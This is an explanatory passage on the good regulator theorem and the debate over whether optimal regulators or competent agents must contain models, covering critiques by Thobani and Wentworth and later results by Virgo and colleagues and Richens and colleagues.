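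The theorem is also discussed in work on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the predictions fail. The neuroscientist Anil Seth discussed the theorem in 2015, and writers on Karl Friston's free energy principle, a related mathematical theory, cite it too. These theories require a generative model, which assigns probabilities to the ways in which hidden causes produce sensations. A regulator can be optimal in the 1970 sense without a generative model, so these theories need other support for that requirement. Virgo and colleagues note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

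Experiments are better evidence that brains contain models. In 1971, a year after the theorem, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that are active when the animal is in a particular place. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) cites these cells as an example of an internal model that an animal uses to find its way.

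Some readers have also applied regulator theorems to artificial neural networks. One commenter under Wentworth's article concludes that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments. But the commenter bases this on Wentworth's repaired theorem, in which a regulator has to store information before it receives its task. The regulator in the 1970 theorem responds to the state immediately, so it doesn't need to store anything.

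Li and colleagues choose not to rely on the 1970 theorem, judging its premises "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings". They don't say which premises they mean, but exact optimality and perfect information about the state are obvious candidates. They still credit the paper with inspiring many people, and they use its idea of defining a model by a structural match as a reference point for their own definition.

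Li and colleagues apply their own test to the network's internal states. A state contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, can recover a simplified description of the world from it. In one network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, a single neuron indicated whether the reviewer's feelings were positive or negative. The function has to be simple because otherwise almost any internal state would qualify. They also call a model "learned" only if an equally simple function could not extract the same description from the raw input.

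By this standard, a program can behave correctly without having a model. Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it predicts every position by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. Under Conant and Ashby's definition, however, a lookup table that gives the best action for each state is a model.

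## Is a regulator that depends on a system a model of it?

To get from their proof to their title, Conant and Ashby need a premise about what counts as a model. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state.
2. Anything whose behaviour is a function of a system's state is a model of that system.
3. So the simplest optimal regulator is a model of the system.

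The proof establishes only line 1. Critics who call the theorem trivial argue that line 2 is false, because it counts things as models that nobody would call models.

Conant and Ashby saw this danger. Before stating the theorem, they try to define "model" and find no obvious point at which the word stops applying. They begin with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral at about one-hundredth scale, and each later example is a little further from a replica. A model of Switzerland may exaggerate the heights of the mountains, a subway map keeps only the connections between stations, and electric current in conducting sheets can model the flow of underground water in Arizona.

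Mathematical definitions didn't settle the matter either. In group theory, a homomorphism h must preserve the group's operation, so that h(a·b) = h(a)·h(b). Sorting whole numbers into even and odd preserves addition, because the parity of a sum depends only on the parities of its parts. Sorting them into prime and not prime doesn't, because 2 + 3 is prime and 3 + 5 is not, though 2, 3 and 5 are all prime. Outside group theory, Conant and Ashby found about as many definitions of isomorphism as of "model". They admitted that one could seemingly make almost any claim true, including their title, "simply by adjusting the definitions". They then chose the mapping h from S to R as a case worth stating. This h has no operation to preserve, so any sorting of the states qualifies.

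### A regulator that ignores the system

Suppose a system has four equally likely states and its regulator has four actions, with these outcomes:

| | State s1 | State s2 | State s3 | State s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action r1 | z1 | z1 | z1 | z1 |
| Action r2 | z2 | z1 | z3 | z4 |
| Action r3 | z2 | z3 | z1 | z4 |
| Action r4 | z2 | z3 | z4 | z1 |

A regulator that always uses r1 always gets z1, so the entropy of its outcome is zero and it is optimal. Its action is also a deterministic function of the state, because it assigns exactly one action, r1, to every state. By the 1970 definition, this regulator is a model of the system, even though its actions carry no information about the state, which has an entropy of 2 bits.

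In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Imran Thobani describes a golf putter on ground sloped so that the ball ends up in the hole when hit at any angle between 60 and 120 degrees. A putter fixed at 63 degrees regulates perfectly, and its angle is a (constant) function of the hole's location, but it doesn't model that location or anything else. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection in *General agents contain world models*. They don't consider a deterministic policy, a fixed rule for choosing actions, meaningful evidence of a model.

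A stricter reading of "simplest" makes the problem worse. The table allows eight optimal mappings, because s1 requires r1 while each of the other three states allows r1 or one alternative. The 1970 proof treats all eight as equally simple. If the simplest mapping were instead the one with the lowest H(R), or the least variety in the regulator's actions, it would be the optimal mapping whose actions carry the least information about the system. This is because, for a deterministic regulator, H(R) equals the information that its actions carry about the state. That is 2 bits for the one-to-one mapping, 0.81 bits for the mapping that uses r2 in s2 and r1 everywhere else, and 0 bits for the constant mapping.

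*Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that the definition also allows the opposite extreme, where a regulator that merely outputs the state it receives counts as a model, however complex the system is. Its actions carry all the information about that state, but it doesn't have to work anything out, because the proof assumes it is given the state.

Wentworth writes that Conant and Ashby's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. If making a model means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them, he considers the title's claim simply false. He accepts the weaker claim that their regulator behaves just like one that first reconstructs the state and then acts on it. Harwood is less critical. He calls one sense in which his own generalised regulator models its environment "slightly trivial", but he keeps the claim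 of equivalence as long as it is read as a claim about behaviour. Such theorems relate a regulator's inputs to its outputs and do not specify how the regulator gets from one to the other.

### Would a one-to-one mapping be enough?

An obvious remedy is to require the regulator to take different actions in different states of the system, which rules out the constant regulator. The internal model principle also requires the controller to follow a rule of its own while the error is zero. Thobani argues that even under this condition, too many things would count as models.

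Thobani's counterexample is a bicycle with a suspension spring, riding over bumpy ground. The spring is the controller, and regulation is perfect whenever the frame is level. Higher ground pushes harder on the spring, so the spring has a different length at each height. He stipulates that each change in height is half the previous one, until the changes are so small that the ground becomes flat. The ground's height therefore follows a fixed rule, and so does the spring's length, because each height corresponds to one length.

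The spring meets both of the principle's criteria, but Thobani argues that it is not a model, for two reasons. First, the spring makes no use of the match, which is only a by-product of the ground pushing on it. Second, nobody can run the spring without the ground. A rider could work out the present height from the spring's length, but couldn't lift the wheel into the air and use the spring to simulate the road ahead.

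The example is contrived, since the frame becomes level only because the road does. The heater's integral controller is a fairer test of the principle, and it does better because it would keep cancelling a constant draught even if someone froze its sensor at zero error. One could therefore amend the principle to require that the outside world stop affecting the controller once regulation is perfect.

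Thobani answers this amendment with the example of a rock on a beach. Waves arrive at regular intervals, alternately high and low. A high first wave flings the rock up the beach, and a low one drags it down to the seabed. No later wave moves it. The rock also contains something that works as a clock, such as a reliable pattern of radiation. The height of the current wave can be worked out from the rock's position and the clock's state, so someone can sort the rock's states into two groups that match high and low waves perfectly, even though the waves no longer affect the rock.

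Thobani concludes that mappings are easy to construct. If people can identify the groups only by looking at the waves, they learn nothing new from the rock. If they use a list instead, it has to be infinitely long, because the clock never returns to an earlier state. He allows that the rock could be useful if the states in each group had something else in common. They might in his own example, because a person who could count the clock's ticks would only need to know whether the count was odd or even and where the rock lay. The stronger objection is that nobody uses the rock this way.

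Thobani's own proposal is also based on use. He suggests that a model must make predictions about its target that an agent can exploit to succeed at some task, so whether something is a model depends partly on who or what is using it. The regulator in the 1970 theorem maps the state directly to an action without predicting anything. If the mapping is one-to-one, an onlooker could infer the state from the regulator's actions, but the regulator itself does not need to.

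This proposal makes every model a kind of representation. Thobani expects disagreement from enactivists, who explain the mind through an organism's interaction with its surroundings and avoid appealing to inner representations. In 2020 Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston interpreted the 1970 theorem as locating the model in the controller's dynamics, including its actions over time. Thobani replies that anyone who uses "model" this way needs another way to exclude springs and rocks. He adds that many researchers want internal models because such models let an animal consider an action's effects without performing it. A model that consists partly of the animal's actions is hard to use for that.

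### Accepting the weak sense

Thobani argues that triviality arguments of this kind leave three options: find a better definition, give up the concept, or accept that it covers far more than people thought. Conant and Ashby can be defended by the third option, because they stated openly that by a model they meant a mapping. Under that definition, the theorem is true. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the view that the mind is a computation, uses a similarly weak sense. It grants that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature, and notes that no one concludes from this that the thermostat is conscious.

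This defence uses "model" in a sense that readers don't expect. Thobani cites a 2020 paper of advice to new robotics students, which invokes both the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle to show that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. A student who took this advice would expect a model to be more than a putter fixed at 63 degrees.

Conant and Ashby claimed a stronger kind of modelling for regulators that sense disturbances directly, because these regulators respond to the same input as the system. But a constant satisfies their equation for isomorphism, so the fixed putter passes this test as well.

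Other writers have looked for a better definition of "model". *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) calls the 1970 notion weak and treats the world and the regulator as two interacting computer programs. Three other attempts show more clearly what a regulator has to do before it can reasonably be called a model.

### A summary stored in advance

Wentworth changes the order in which information arrives. His regulator first receives data X about the system's state S, stores a summary M, and loses access to X. It then receives Y, which determines its task, and chooses its action using only M and Y. The aim is to maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcome, while storing as little information as possible.

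Suppose X is a barometer reading and S is whether it will rain tomorrow. Given the reading, the probability of rain is p. The regulator can accept or refuse a bet that costs c and pays 1 if it rains, so it should accept when p is greater than c. If the price is always 0.5, M only needs to record whether p is above or below 0.5. But suppose the price can be anything between 0 and 1, and M doesn't distinguish p = 0.3 from p = 0.6. At a price of 0.45, the regulator should refuse in the first case and accept in the second, but it has to act the same way in both. For the regulator to be optimal at every price, M must record p itself.

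Wentworth's general proof has the same two halves. If two sets of data give the same posterior (the probability distribution over S given the data), the same choices are best in every task, so a regulator that stores as little as possible stores the same M for both. If they give different posteriors, M has to differ too, provided that some possible task has a different best action under each. So M matches the posterior one-to-one, although the regulator can encode it in any way.

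M is much closer to what people mean by a model. It contains probabilities about the system, remains available after the data have gone, and guides the regulator's choice, so it comes close to meeting Thobani's demands. Wentworth needs strict conditions to get this stronger result. A regulator with plenty of memory could keep the raw data, and one with a single fixed task could keep much less than the posterior.

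*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* objects that theorems of this kind only restate a known fact about minimal sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps everything relevant to some question, and a minimal one keeps nothing else. If the question is what state the system is in, the posterior is such a summary. The article adds that a regulator with a fixed utility function needs to model only the utility of its policies, not the whole environment. Wentworth replied that he fully endorsed this view of the original theorem and, at least somewhat, of his own. His theorem still identifies a situation in which a regulator needs the full summary, because it has to store information before it learns the task. *Natural Abstraction*, a later article, extends the question to when agents with different goals would choose to keep the same information.

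### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues keep the claim about every good regulator but let the model depend on an observer. They prove that if an agent and its environment can stay inside the good set forever, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently.

For example, a thermostat might control a room that warms by 1°C each minute while the heater is on and cools by 1°C each minute while it is off. At the end of each minute, the thermostat reads the temperature. It switches the heater on at 20°C or below, switches it off at 23°C or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. Starting at 20°C with the heater on, the room warms to 23°C, cools to 20°C and repeats the cycle. The temperature at the start of a minute is therefore always 20, 21 or 22°C when the heater is on, and 21, 22 or 23°C when it is off. An observer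 can treat these two sets as what the thermostat "believes" in each of its two states.

For the beliefs to be consistent, each new set must include every temperature that the old set, the heater's action and the new reading allow. If the heater is on and the reading is 23°C, the temperature must be 23°C. The thermostat then switches off, and the set for "off" includes 23°C. The new set may be wider than the evidence requires, because the definition allows the agent to forget. The general proof uses the same construction. Virgo and colleagues take a set of joint states that the agent and environment never leave, and for each state of the agent they list the environment states that occur with it in the set. Since the pair never leaves the set, the next environment state is always on the list for the agent's next state.

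The theorem needs neither optimality nor perfect information, but it applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "beliefs" about the door never change, and Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial. Their opposite example is a detective who searches for clues, questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. They expect the beliefs attributed to the detective to reflect what the detective really knows. The thermostat falls in between, because it distinguishes two sets of temperatures but does not record the exact reading.

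Virgo and colleagues therefore openly allow trivial models. They do not conclude, as Conant and Ashby did, that a designer must begin by building a model, and they leave a fuller account of what makes a model non-trivial for later work. The observer also has to choose where the agent ends, what its goal is and which set of joint states to use, and different choices can yield different beliefs. They accept this. They also see some kinship with enactivism, because their models arise from the agent's dynamics and are not used to explain them. By Thobani's standard, the thermostat still has no model unless it can use the beliefs attributed to it as predictions.

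### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask what someone can learn about an environment from the choices of an agent that is competent at many goals. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. The effects of each action in a given state have fixed probabilities. The agent follows a deterministic policy based on its history and current goal. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance.

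Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. An experimenter gives an agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press button A and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pulls, or press button B and then have it open more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely option. If the lever works 30 per cent of the time, the agent will press B when k is small and A when k is large, switching at around 30. The experimenter can estimate the probability from the switching point without looking inside the agent.

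Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and P̂ the estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.02 when n is 1,001. They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

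*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to environments they can see only in part. For agents that choose at random in a fully visible environment, the proof requires δ to be below one half and gives less accurate estimates than for deterministic agents. An agent that chooses at random therefore still has to learn how its environment works.

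The experimenter recovers predictions about what each action will do, which is far more than a mapping from states to actions. This result requires a demanding assumption about the agent's competence. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only goals that it must reach on its next step, the experimenter may learn nothing about the probabilities from its policy, even if the policy is optimal. Conant and Ashby's 1970 regulator, which has one goal and acts once, is closer to that agent than to the one in their main theorem.

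Their main theorem also shows only that the policy encodes a model, and they say explicitly that it doesn't show that the agent uses one to plan. A vast table listing a good action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem. An experimenter could meet Thobani's requirement by extracting predictions from the table and using them, but then the experimenter would be using them, not the agent.
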